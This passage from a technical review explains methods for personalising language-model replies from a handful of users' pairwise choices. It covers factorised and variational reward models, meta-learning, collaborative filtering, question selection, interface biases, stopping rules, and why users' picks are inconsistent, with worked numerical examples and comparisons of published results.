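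The claim that about ten choices are enough rests mainly on tests with simulated users. In one dataset, a language model simulated 84 users, each with two traits drawn from a list of seven opposed pairs, such as brief or wordy. Replies steered by PReF beat the unsteered model's replies 77% of the time after five choices, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty, so most of the improvement came within the first ten choices. The second dataset used requests and replies from PRISM, but language models made the choices. PReF needs several people to judge the same pair, and the real PRISM participants had hardly any pairs in common. On this dataset, the win rate was 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten. Steering with a pooled reward model gave win rates about 10% lower on PRISM and more than 25% lower on the first dataset.

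Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each made 15 picks and then compared steered replies with GPT-4o's ordinary ones on 15 more requests. The volunteers preferred the steered replies in 67% of comparisons (95% interval, 57% to 77%). This is encouraging because the base functions came from the simulated users. But the volunteers did not compare replies steered for them with replies steered for someone else, so some of the gain may come from changes most people would like.

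### Mixtures of typical users

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a blend of a few prototypes. In one of its two models, replies and users' ideals are points in the same space, and a reply scores higher the closer it is to the user's ideal point. That ideal point is a weighted average of K prototype points, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. This model suits the user whose ideal reply is about 150 words. The other model scores a reply by how well it matches a direction that depends on the request, and this direction is a blend of K prototype directions, weighted in the same way. The system has to learn only K weights for a new user, and before that user's first choice it can use the average weights of existing users.

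LoRe blends scores instead of ideal points. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as expressing each person's reward as a weighted combination of basis reward functions, with the weights learned separately for each user. Lee and colleagues' formula for this family of methods also requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. This restriction keeps estimates within reasonable bounds when a user has made few choices. But if every basis function scores a polite reply above a blunt one, every blend will too, so the system can't represent a user who prefers bluntness, however many choices that user makes. PReF allows negative weights, so it can reverse a basis function's ranking.

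PAL's most striking result comes from a version of a Reddit summary dataset with simulated users, most of whom always prefer the longer summary while the rest always prefer the shorter one. Given ten picks from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of their other picks, compared with 55.4% for a model tuned on everyone's picks together. P-DPO, which learns a vector for each known user, scored 91% on those users but only 55% on new ones. The test shows that PAL can place new users quickly under nearly ideal conditions, with two groups of users and two prototypes.

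### Estimating a range of user vectors

A single user vector contains no record of how many picks it rests on. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces it with a distribution. A network called an encoder reads the user's picks and outputs a bell curve for each number in the vector. The reward model then scores replies using a vector drawn from those curves. This approximates a posterior without fitting anything for the new user. Training minimises

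prediction loss + β × KL(the user's curves ‖ standard bell curves)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the user's curves depart from the prior. It keeps the encoder from making confident estimates without evidence, but it also pushes training toward a model that ignores the user vector.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that knowing the user raises the probability the model gives to each actual pick from 0.60 to 0.65. That reduces the prediction loss by ln(0.65/0.60), or 0.08, per pick. To convey information about the user, the encoder has to move a curve away from the prior, say to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which adds a penalty of 0.82 if β is 1. The penalty applies once per user and the reduction applies to every pick, so using the vector lowers the total loss only from about the eleventh pick. With five picks per user, training reaches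 a lower total by giving everyone the same standard curves. The vector then carries no information, and VPL becomes a pooled model. This is called posterior collapse, and Lee and colleagues, citing work by Gihoon Kim and Euntai Kim (2026), attribute it to the fact that VPL infers each user separately, from sparse picks.

Their own method, variational reward factorisation, connects users through shared bases. It works in four steps.

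1. An encoder turns each of the user's picks into a bell curve.
2. The method multiplies these curves together, so that the more certain ones count for more. If one pick puts a coordinate at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another puts it at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the result is 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.45.
3. It compares the user's curve with K shared bases, which are also bell curves, and gives more weight to the bases that are closer in both position and width.
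4. The weights combine K base reward functions into one score.

Training also pulls a prediction toward 50% when the base functions disagree. If two equally weighted functions both score reply A higher than reply B by 1, the predicted chance that the user picks A is 73%. If one scores A higher by 3 and the other scores B higher by 1, the average difference is still 1 in A's favour, but the predicted chance falls to 65%. The prior is a mixture of the base functions instead of a single central curve, so the penalty is small for a user whose preferences are close to any one of them.

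Lee and colleagues tested this on PersonalLLM, a dataset with simulated users, at its most varied setting. Given a small set of picks from each new user, the method correctly predicted 95.1% of their other picks, compared with 90.5% for the pooled model. On real users from PRISM, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. One weakness is that the user's curve gets narrower with every pick, even if the picks contradict each other, because the encoder reads the pairs one at a time.

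### Training a model to adapt

Meta-learning trains a model to adapt to new users. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) does this without a user vector. It puts several choices from one simulated user into a language model's prompt, adds another request from the same user, and trains the model to be more likely to write the reply that user preferred. After training on many different users, the model should be able to adapt to a new user in the same way. In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer.

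The main test used 1,500 simulated personas and a language model as judge. The tuned model won 65.7% of comparisons against the original Llama 3.2 3B when it had one pick from the user, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. A model tuned with the same loss but without examples from the user, listed in the results as IPO, won 72.4%. On these figures, the user's picks added about ten percentage points when there were eight of them and nothing when there were four. The rest of the gain over the original model came from tuning that was not specific to the user.

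Singh and colleagues then tested the model with 50 real people, who labelled some pairs and then compared replies to 11 new questions. They preferred the personalised replies to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate replies from the dataset 72% of the time. Neither of these other models was trained on the pooled preferences, so the study cannot separate the effect of knowing the person from that of preference tuning in general.

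Meta Reward Modeling, the method of Cai and colleagues, applies the idea to factorised rewards. It keeps a shared set of starting weights, w_0, and adapts them to a user with a small step:

w_user = w_0 − α × (gradient of the loss on the user's picks)

An outer loop then checks how well the adapted weights predict other picks by the same user, and changes both w_0 and the base functions to improve those predictions. So w_0 is chosen to work well after one step of adaptation, rather than to describe the average user without it. Training without meta-learning lowered accuracy on new PRISM users from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the pooled model's 64.2%.

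### Borrowing from similar users

Collaborative filtering, the method behind many film and shopping recommendations, predicts a user's preferences from the choices of people who have agreed with them in the past. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph in which users and replies are nodes, and each link records that a user preferred or rejected a reply. A neural network passes information along these links in several rounds and produces a vector for each user. Information can pass between two users who have never judged the same pair if each has judged some of the same pairs as a third user.

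A newcomer gets a weighted average of the vectors of their neighbours, the users who liked some of the same replies. Neighbours whose predicted preferences better match the newcomer's picks get more weight. Suppose the newcomer has made three picks, and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.8 for one neighbour and 0.4 for another. At the standard setting, the first neighbour gets (0.8/0.4)³ = 8 times as much weight as the second. Bayes' rule would give the same 8-to-1 odds that the newcomer has the first neighbour's preferences rather than the second's, if both were equally likely at the start.

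Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on 10,000 simulated users, split either into two groups with about 8 choices per user or into four groups with 16. They report that it predicted preferences better than earlier personalised reward models did, for both known and new users. Every member of a group ranks the same quality first, such as honesty or helpfulness, so a new user always has nearly the same preferences as thousands of others.

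### Results on real people's choices

Two teams have compared several of these methods on real people's choices. Both used PRISM and the original Reddit summaries, where paid annotators made the choices. Cai and colleagues adapted to each new PRISM user with half of their roughly six conversations, and to each new Reddit annotator with 50 choices. The table shows how often each method predicted a new user's remaining choices. The Reddit figures are for training on 150 choices from each known annotator.

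| Method | PRISM, tested by Cai and colleagues | Reddit, tested by Cai and colleagues | PRISM, tested by Lee and colleagues | Reddit, tested by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 64.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 60.4% |
| VPL | 64.0% | 67.9% | 58.8% | 56.7% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 66.7% | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.8% | 59.7% | 61.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.5% | – | – |
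| Variational reward factorisation | – | – | 61.6% | 62.4% |

In each test, the best method scores between 0.7 and 2 points above the pooled model, which ignores the user, and the people who ran the test had designed that method. VPL scores below the pooled model in all four columns, and PAL and LoRe do in about half of them. Cai and colleagues also report 65.2% on PRISM for a second version of their method, but that version processes the replies with a newer pretrained model than the pooled baseline does.

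The gains were 36 points with simulated users but only one or two with real ones. The data may explain part of this gap. Chen and colleagues point out that existing datasets come from annotators who worked to strict rubrics, and people who follow the same instructions will differ less than they would without them. PRISM's small number of choices per person may also contribute. It is also possible that people mostly agree about which of two replies is better, which would fit the wider finding that individual tuning adds little to pooled tuning.

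### Tastes outside the learned directions

All these methods assume that a few directions, prototypes or neighbours can describe a new user. Simulated users can't test this assumption, because their designers gave them tastes that fit it. Singh and colleagues did so deliberately. They added details to each persona until those details determined its picks, reducing the uncertainty in each pick from that of a 66–34 split to that of a 97–3 split. They also regenerated data when the personas disagreed too much with one another, because adaptation depends on users having something in common.

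A user may care whether replies use metric units when the system's base functions cover only length and formality. If metric replies are no more likely than the others to be long or formal, her picks will be effectively random with respect to those functions. The system will then fit weights near zero and predict about 50% for every pair, however many picks she makes. If the metric replies happen to be more formal, the system will put weight on formality and start writing formally.

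A decomposition tends to drop directions that matter to few users, because it keeps the ones that account for the most variation in the whole table. A direction's contribution grows with the share of users who care about it and with the square of how much they care. If every user has a weight of 1 or −1 on formality, that direction contributes 1 × 1² = 1. If 2% of users have a weight of 3 on metric units, that direction contributes only 0.02 × 3² = 0.18, although those users care three times as much. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six base functions on PRISM, and Cai and colleagues found little beyond two. Both results are averages over users, so another direction that mattered a great deal to one person in fifty would hardly change them.

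None of these studies isolates users of this kind. The closest evidence is PReF's performance on PersonalLLM in tests by Lee and colleagues. PReF predicted 94.4% of the choices of users it had trained on but 81.1% for new users, well below the pooled model's 90.5%. Missing directions could cause such a drop, but variational reward factorisation did well on the same population, so the more likely cause is how PReF estimates a new user's vector. Its penalty pulls the vector towards zero, which represents a user with no preferences, rather than towards the average user, whose preferences predicted choices well here.

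A system can check for the problem by holding back some of a user's picks. If, after several dozen picks, the user vector still predicts the held-back ones no better than the pooled model does, it is not capturing what the user cares about. The designer can then add weights on named features for that user alone, or keep the default.

### Shrinkage towards the average user

Shrinkage means pulling an uncertain estimate towards the population average. It reduces the average error because most people are fairly typical, but it does the most harm to people who are not. How much harm it does depends on how the system represents the population.

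Suppose nine in ten users have a weight of −1 on brevity, so they pick the shorter reply 27% of the time, and one in ten has a weight of +1 and picks it 73% of the time. The table gives the predicted chance that a new user picks the shorter reply next. Its last column is for the earlier user who picked the shorter reply 9 times in 12.

| What the system assumes about users | No picks yet | Shorter reply in 3 of 4 | Shorter reply in 9 of 12 |
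|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around zero, standard deviation 1 | 50% | 62% | 69% |
| Bell curve around the average user (−0.8), standard deviation 0.6 | 31% | 42% | 53% |
| The two actual groups | 32% | 48% | 72% |

The second row has the correct average and spread, but it models users like this one as rare extremes of a single population. Even after she picks the shorter reply 9 times out of 12, its prediction is little better than an even split. The third row models her as a member of a small but ordinary group, and its prediction is close to 73%. This difference is the argument for PAL's prototypes and for the mixture prior in variational reward factorisation, provided the minority is large enough for training to give it its own prototype.

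With four picks, even the two-group system slightly favors the longer reply. This is the better guess because 55% of people with that record belong to the majority. The prediction is wrong for the other 45%, and only more picks can distinguish them from the majority.

Meta Reward Modeling also shrinks a user's weights toward w_0, because it moves them only one small step from there. To protect unusual users, Cai and colleagues count a user's loss more heavily during training when the adapted model predicts that user's choices badly. On PRISM, this raised accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new users from 37.2% to 37.9%.

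An accuracy below 50% could be mostly due to chance, though it suggests that the system has these users' tastes backwards. If every user's picks were 65% predictable and each user had 11 test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth of users would average about 40% by chance alone. To find out whether a minority is badly served, researchers would have to identify the worst-served users on one set of picks and measure the system's accuracy for them on another.

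## Choosing which pairs to show and how to show them

A system needs fewer picks from a new user if it uses data from other users or asks better questions. A pick helps only if the user was reacting to the replies themselves, which depends on how the screen presents them, and only if the answer could change the system's estimate of the user's preferences, which depends on which pair it shows.

### Order, length and labels

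People may favour the reply on one side of the screen. Suppose a user has no preference about length but picks the left-hand reply 60% of the time. If the interface always puts the shorter reply on the left, she will pick it about 29 times in 48, which will look like a mild preference for brevity. Randomizing the order removes this bias on average, but in a short record the shorter reply can still land mostly on one side by chance. If the system tosses a coin for each of 12 pairs, then in about 15% of records the shorter reply will land on the same side at least 9 times. Putting it on the left in six pairs and on the right in the other six, in shuffled order, avoids this.

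The system can also measure the lean by adding a constant, b, to the user's logistic regression. If d is the left reply's features minus the right reply's, b captures the pull of the left side:

P(left over right) = logistic(w · d + b)

For this user, w is 0 and b is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Statisticians were adding order effects to the Bradley–Terry model by 1977, according to *DIAL* (2026). The method works only if the order varies and the system records it. If the shorter reply is always on the left, no amount of data will separate w from b.

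Bias toward the first or second option can vary with the kind of question. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) showed an automated judge each pair in both orders. In one study, the judge favoured the second option by 3.6 percentage points. In the other, it had almost no average bias, yet swapping the order changed its verdict on about 9% of pairs in both studies. People may have a stronger, weaker or opposite bias, so designers should measure the effect on their own users.

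Length is harder to deal with, because users may care about it and because its effect can hide their other preferences. Suppose one reply is both shorter and funnier than the other, and its shortness adds 3 to its score. A user with a weight of +1 on humour will pick it 98% of the time, and a user with a weight of −1 will still pick it 88% of the time, so it would take many picks to tell these two users apart. If the replies are equally long, the figures are 73% and 27%.

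To make matched pairs, a language model can write one reply and then rewrite it with a single quality changed. Rewrites tend to change other things too, so the system should score both versions on all its features and discard pairs that differ too much elsewhere. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) favored similar pairs in their method for teaching robots how a person wants them to move. They gave each pair a penalty that falls as the gap between its largest and second-largest feature differences grows. A pair with differences of 2 and 0.5 gets a penalty 1.5 lower than a pair with differences of 2 and 2. These pairs are easy to interpret, but they don't directly test how the user trades one quality against another, so the system should also show some pairs that differ in several qualities.

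The screen should hide model names, because a user who recognises one may vote based on its reputation. The same goes for labels such as "personalised for you".

### Forced picks, "no difference" and strength scales

When users have to pick one option, even a slight preference will show up over many pairs. But a user who sees no difference has to guess, and her guess looks the same in the data as a real preference. A "no difference" button removes many of these guesses, but it also lets users hide a slight preference or skip the effort of comparing.

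Bıyık and colleagues extend the logistic model to cover the button. They add a threshold, δ, for the smallest difference a user notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − (s_A − s_B)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + (s_A − s_B)))

The remaining probability goes to "about equal". When δ is 0, that probability is 0 and the formula is the usual one. The table uses a δ of 1, as they did.

| Score difference | Forced pick: better reply | With button: better reply | With button: worse reply | With button: "about equal" |
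|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| 3 | 95% | 88% | 2% | 10% |

At a difference of 1, users who must pick choose the worse reply about one time in four. With the button, fewer than one in five of the remaining picks are wrong. An "about equal" answer is also evidence that the user cares little about the features on which the replies differ. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, the button consistently reduced wrong answers. However, the simulated users followed the formula exactly, and real users will differ in how readily they press the button. The system can estimate δ separately for each user, but this gives it one more number to learn.

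With a strength scale, the user says whether the chosen reply is slightly better or much better. Unlike a forced pick, "slightly better" suggests an upper limit on the difference between the two scores. But people use "slightly" and "much" differently, so the system has to learn each user's cutoff between them. The extra decision also takes time the user could spend on another pair. A scale therefore makes most sense when reading the replies takes much longer than answering, as with long texts, and least sense for images that a user judges in a second or two.

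### Repeated pairs and the log

Showing a few pairs twice measures test–retest agreement, which is how often a person makes the same choice both times. The repeat should come well after the original and with the sides swapped, because a user who picks the same side both times may be clicking by position. A handful of repeats gives only a rough measure of one person's consistency. If a user makes the same choice on 8 of 10 repeated pairs, the 95% interval for their true rate runs from 44% to 97%. Across a hundred users, the same repeats give a good measure of how well the screen works. The agreement rate also limits how accurately anyone can predict a user's choices.

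The choice alone is not enough to log. A later analysis will need:

- the request, both outputs in full, and the model version and settings that produced them
- the side on which each output appeared
- the answers on offer and the one the user gave, including skips and corrections
- the time of the answer and how long it took
- whether the pair was a repeat
- how the system chose the pair, and what it predicted beforehand.

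The last item matters because an adaptive system often favours pairs whose answers it can't predict, so its accuracy on those pairs will understate its accuracy on ordinary ones. Reserving perhaps one pair in five for random selection gives a fairer test.

### How much a question is expected to reveal

A pair is worth showing if its answer is hard to predict because the system doesn't know the user's taste. An answer can also be hard to predict because the user has no preference between the two replies, so always showing the least predictable pair can waste questions.

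Expected information gain separates the two. It uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. An answer that could go either way with equal chance has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. For a predicted chance p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected gain from a pair is the entropy of the system's prediction minus the average entropy that would remain if the user's weights were known.

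Suppose a user's weight on brevity is either +2 or −2, with equal probability. The system can show her a pair in which reply A is one unit shorter than reply B. If her weight is +2, she picks A 88% of the time, and if it is −2, she picks A 12% of the time. Averaged over both weights, the probability that she picks A is 50%, so her choice has an entropy of 1 bit. If the system knew her weight, 0.53 bits of entropy would remain, because she doesn't always pick the higher-scoring reply. Her choice is therefore expected to give 0.47 bits of information about her weight.

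If two replies are equally good and the same length, the prediction is again 50%, but it would be 50% whatever her weight. Knowing the weight would still leave 1 bit of uncertainty about her choice, so the information gain is zero.

A choice reveals more about a user's preferences when the two options differ more. If the score is linear, a difference of half a unit yields 0.16 bits and a difference of two units yields 0.87 bits. But the score may not be linear. For example, a choice between a 20-word reply and a 2,000-word one would reveal little about a user who wants 150 words and dislikes both.

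Adding a "no difference" button with δ at 1 raises the information gain on the one-unit pair from 0.47 to 0.52 bits. Pressing the button doesn't help distinguish a weight of +2 from −2, but when users do pick an option, they are right 94% of the time instead of 88%.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with an older rule called volume removal, which scores a pair by how evenly the predicted answers split. They proved that two identical options get the highest possible score under that rule. For example, a robot might ask whether to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody could answer. They tested both rules on 15 people in two computer simulations and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they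 also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. The groups were small and the tests covered only movement, but the flaw in volume removal is mathematical and would also apply to text.

*APReL* (2021), a software library for learning preferences from comparisons, also offers selection rules based on disagreement, regret and random draws from the posterior.

### Learning a whole taste or finding one good answer

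The best question also depends on how the system will use the answer. A system that will use a stored preference for months needs information about every feature that later requests might involve. PReF, the factorised method of Shenfeld and colleagues, gathers this information by finding the direction in which the user vector is most uncertain, then generating two replies at opposite ends of it.

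For the user whose shorter replies never had headings, the most uncertain direction is the difference between her two weights. Measured along directions of equal length, the standard deviation is 1 for the difference and 0.41 for the sum. PReF's rule would therefore select a comparison between a short reply with headings and a long one without them.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, avoid asking questions that the user's earlier picks already answer. For example, those picks may show that a user will give up some clarity in code for a large gain in accuracy. If a new reply loses clarity and gains hardly any accuracy, the user's choice can be inferred from the earlier picks, even when the reward model is uncertain about the pair. The method drops such replies and looks for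 pairs on which the user's known preferences conflict.

A system that only has to answer one request can ask far fewer questions. If a user wants a dinner suggestion and has already rejected everything spicy, the system doesn't need to learn how much chilli she prefers. Its remaining questions should compare the dishes that might still be her favourite.

### UserAlign

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, a method for this second task. For each request, it works as follows.

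1. A model generates a pool of 20 texts or 40 images. Half come from the plain request, and half from prompts about different interests a user might have. A pretrained network turns each candidate into a list of 64 or 512 features.
2. UserAlign fits the weights that best explain the user's picks so far and takes the candidate with the highest score as the current favourite.
3. Among all the weights that are still plausible, it looks for the candidate that could beat the favourite by the widest margin. This is the challenger.
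4. If that margin is no more than a threshold, ε, UserAlign stops and returns the favourite. Otherwise, it asks the user to choose between the favourite and the challenger.
5. It rules out every set of weights that scores the rejected candidate above the chosen one, and returns to step 2.

Step 5 assumes that each pick is free of error. Pădurean and colleagues also tested a cautious version that allows for noise and is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal candidate. In simulations with ε at 0, it had not finished by the limit of 199 questions. The version that assumes error-free picks needed 19 to 21 questions on average for text and 49 for images, and its final choice beat the model's ordinary answer in 95% to 100% of cases.

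Those counts are less impressive than they look. If a user never contradicts herself, a knockout contest finds the best of 20 candidates in 19 comparisons and the best of 40 in 39, without any features or weights. UserAlign needs fewer questions than a knockout when it can stop early or when the pool is large. With ε at 0.5, it needed 11 questions on food, and its choice still beat the ordinary answer every time. With a pool of 1,000 food answers, its choice won 91% of the time after 10 questions, whereas a knockout would need 999.

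Pădurean and colleagues then recruited 960 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person got one question, such as what to cook for dinner or what a video game hero should look like. Half followed their own preferences and half played a persona. Participants made 10 picks for food questions and 20 for image questions, without knowing which method had chosen the pairs. They then compared the method's selection with the model's ordinary answer. The table shows how often participants preferred the selection. "Random pairs" means the system fitted the same kind of weights to randomly chosen pairs.

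| | Food, 5 picks | Food, 10 picks | Images, 10 picks | Images, 20 picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own preferences, UserAlign | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |
| Own preferences, random pairs | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| Persona, UserAlign | 82.5% | 89.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| Persona, random pairs | 71.7% | 78.3% | 75.6% | 81.5% |

A candidate drawn at random from the pool won only 42% to 47% of the time, so asking people clearly helped. Choosing the pairs cleverly added less. For people following their own preferences, it added 9 points on food and 3 on images after the full set of picks, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. The advantage was more reliable for people playing a persona, perhaps because the persona's brief description made their answers more consistent.

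The final comparison may also overstate how well both methods work. Participants had often picked the winning candidate in earlier rounds, and may have stuck with it over an answer they hadn't seen before. UserAlign avoids repeating pairs, so the study didn't measure how consistent people were. UserAlign also starts afresh with every request, and few people would make ten picks each time they had an everyday question, such as what to have for dinner.

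### When every question is also an answer

In a chat, the two replies on the screen are often the only ones the user gets, and a pair that reveals a lot about her preferences may include a reply she finds useless. Researchers call this a dueling bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. At each turn, the system picks two options, records which one wins, and is penalized for any weakness in either.

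The payment is called regret. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, use a version called strong regret, which adds up how far both replies fall short of the best available one:

regret = 2 × U(best) − U(first reply) − U(second reply)

Here U is the reply's value to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the best reply is worth 1 and the system shows replies worth 0.9 and 0.4, the regret is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. Since the system has to show two different replies, there would be some regret even if it knew the user's preferences perfectly. If the second-best reply is worth 0.9, the minimum regret is 0.1, and the excess regret is 0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6.

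Puech and colleagues published a tutoring benchmark in October 2026 to measure this. Students arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For every question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or guiding questions, and the student chooses between the resulting answers. A language model simulates each student from a written profile, and its choices also supply the values used to compute regret.

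The CODuel method starts with no data. After each student's session, it updates its estimate of how tastes vary across the population and uses that estimate as the prior for the next student. A gate switches the prior off unless predictions made with it have been more accurate than those of a learner that treats each student separately. The table shows how much of the excess regret from showing random pairs each approach removed, for three groups of 350 new students.

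| Approach | Eight new profiles | Mixed traits | Mixed traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair of styles for everyone | 5% | 17% | 22% |
| CODuel without earlier students' data | 30% | 27% | 28% |
| Best competing method | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| CODuel | 48% | 44% | 46% |
| Best linear rule for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Using earlier sessions helped more as more students arrived. Excess regret per student was 14% to 16% lower than in the version without them for the first quarter of arrivals, and 27% to 31% lower for the last quarter.

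The results also suggest that shrinking estimates too far towards the average user can make them worse. Two competing methods that mainly learn a population average did worse on the eight new profiles than learning each student alone. On the students used for development, modelling the population as one tight cluster raised excess regret by 16%, but a single bell curve with the right spread did as well as a mixture of groups. In a simulated population with no shared tastes, CODuel without its gate had 13% more excess regret than learning each user alone.

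CODuel looks ahead by showing a worse pair now if the answer should improve later pairs, but this lowered excess regret by only 0.5% on the development students, which could be chance. With 24 questions and six styles, pairs chosen without looking ahead may already reveal enough about a student's preferences. T-POP applies the dueling-bandit idea while the model is writing a reply.

Evidence from humans is limited. Two of the researchers judged 204 comparisons on behalf of the described students. The simulated judge agreed with one researcher 74% of the time and the other 73%, while the researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. These results support using the judge to interpret a written profile, but they don't show what real students would choose. Puech and colleagues also warn that the style a student prefers may not be the one that teaches best.

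### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of picks, like Midjourney's. It is easy to explain and lets users see their progress, but people with clear tastes have to make more picks than necessary, and those with complicated tastes don't make enough.

Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty and stop when no available question is expected to reveal more information than its penalty. They proved that this rule maximizes total information minus total penalties, because further questions become less informative on average. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 bits per question and the weight on brevity is again +2 or −2. The first one-unit pair is expected to provide 0.47 bits and the second 0.21. If the two answers agree, as they will 79% of the time, the system assigns 98% probability to one of the weights. A third pair would then provide only 0.04 bits on average, so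 the system stops. If the answers disagree, the probabilities return to 50–50 and the system continues.

It is hard to decide how much information another question must provide to justify asking it, since nobody knows how many bits a minute of a user's time is worth. Learning more about the weights may also have no practical value if every plausible set of weights would lead to the same reply. UserAlign avoids this by basing its threshold on how much better another candidate could still be. For a system that stores preferences, a practical alternative is to stop when recent picks no longer improve its predictions on the randomly chosen pairs. Users should be able to stop whenever they like, and the system can save questions for later sessions.

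### How an early mistake can persist

Adaptive questions depend on earlier answers, so a mistaken answer affects later questions as well as the estimate. UserAlign is especially vulnerable to such mistakes. If its candidates differ only in spiciness and a user who wants mild food taps the spicy dish by accident, UserAlign rules out every weight that favours mild food. The spiciest dish becomes the favourite, and because no remaining weight favours a challenger, the method stops after one question and recommends that dish.

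If the dishes had more features, UserAlign would ask more questions, but all the weights it still considered would get her preference between the first two dishes wrong. If her later picks contradict the slip so that no weights fit all her picks, UserAlign uses the best-fitting weights and stops. Someone who misclicks 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one slip in ten picks. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people have clear and stable preferences within a short task, which is plausible for choosing dinner but doesn't prevent misclicks.

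Market researchers met the same problem in conjoint analysis, which estimates the value of product features from people's choices. Some of their adaptive questionnaires ruled out weights after each answer, much as UserAlign does. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, warned that errors propagate in such methods and proposed a version that accounts for them. *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* also notes that the original approach performs worse when errors are frequent. In *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, a questionnaire designed to withstand errors outperformed existing ones in most cases, both in simulations and in an online experiment with 500 people.

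A system that allows for noise can recover from a mistaken pick. In the example with weights of +2 and −2, one wrong pick leaves the system 88% sure of the wrong weight. One correct pick brings it back to 50%, and a second makes it 88% sure of the right one. Recovery can still be slow if the system stops asking questions that would expose the error. *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up* (Rulison and Loken, 2009) showed that in computerised tests that adapt to the student's answers, early mistakes by able students can lead to considerable underestimates of their ability, even when the test has 45 questions.

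Filtering out contradictory answers can make the estimate of a user's preferences worse. Zhang and colleagues' method for code and other text discards a pick when all the preferences it has already inferred strongly favor the other option. This protects the estimate from a later mistake, but if the early picks were mistaken, the filter may discard the corrections.

Some simple precautions help limit the effect of mistaken choices. An undo button lets users correct slips they notice. Starting with a few varied pairs, before adapting to the user's answers, keeps any one answer from determining which pairs come next. The system can also return to the early choice that most changed its estimate of the user's preferences and show that pair again with the sides swapped. If the user now picks the other reply, the system should ask more questions before relying on either answer.

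## When a user's choices are inconsistent

A user who picks the shorter of two replies today may pick the longer one when shown the same pair next week. The logistic choice model treats every such reversal as random, but reversals have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Four causes of inconsistency

A slip is a pick the user didn't intend, because she tapped the wrong image or misread a reply, and it can happen with any pair. Near-indifference affects only pairs whose options she likes about equally, and she means each pick. The table shows how often a user who follows the logistic model would reverse her choice on a second showing, with and without slips.

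| Difference between the two scores | No slips | One pick in ten is a slip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 39% | 43% |
| 3 | 9% | 24% |
| 5 | 1% | 19% |

The two columns are almost the same for close pairs, so repeating those pairs reveals little about slips. Reversals on pairs with an obvious winner are much better evidence of slips.

A third cause is context, which means anything besides the two outputs that affects the pick. In the attraction effect, an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. Suppose a user likes a watercolour and a sharp photograph equally, and the system adds a blurred version of the photograph to the grid. She probably won't pick the blurred one, but she may now pick the sharp one more often. This is inconsistent with Luce's rule, in which a new option can only take picks away from the others. The effect needs at least three options, so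 it is a bigger concern for grids than for pairs.

A user may also answer "Which is better?" differently from "Which would you rather have received?", or favour the option on one side of the screen. When context causes the inconsistency, her picks are fairly steady until the circumstances change.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wording in a dataset where people rated how harmful requests were, from 0 to 100. When the same person rated two requests that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

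The fourth cause is that the user had no preference until the system asked. Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever stands out at the time, and that they will answer questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, one participant rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a PRISM participant's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 of these to the lack of any real opinion and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, a split that depends on their judgement of which exchanges people could have an opinion about. Some of the variation may also come from people using the rating scale differently from day to day, a problem that forced choices avoid.

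Constructed preferences tend to look erratic. The user's picks conflict with her picks on related pairs and follow whichever feature is most noticeable. But constructed preferences can also look stable, because choosing can change what people like. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites several studies in which people came to like an option more after picking it and less after rejecting it. A user who picks a watercolour almost at random may pick it again next time. Her consistency would not show that she preferred watercolours before the first question, although the system can still use the preference if it lasts.

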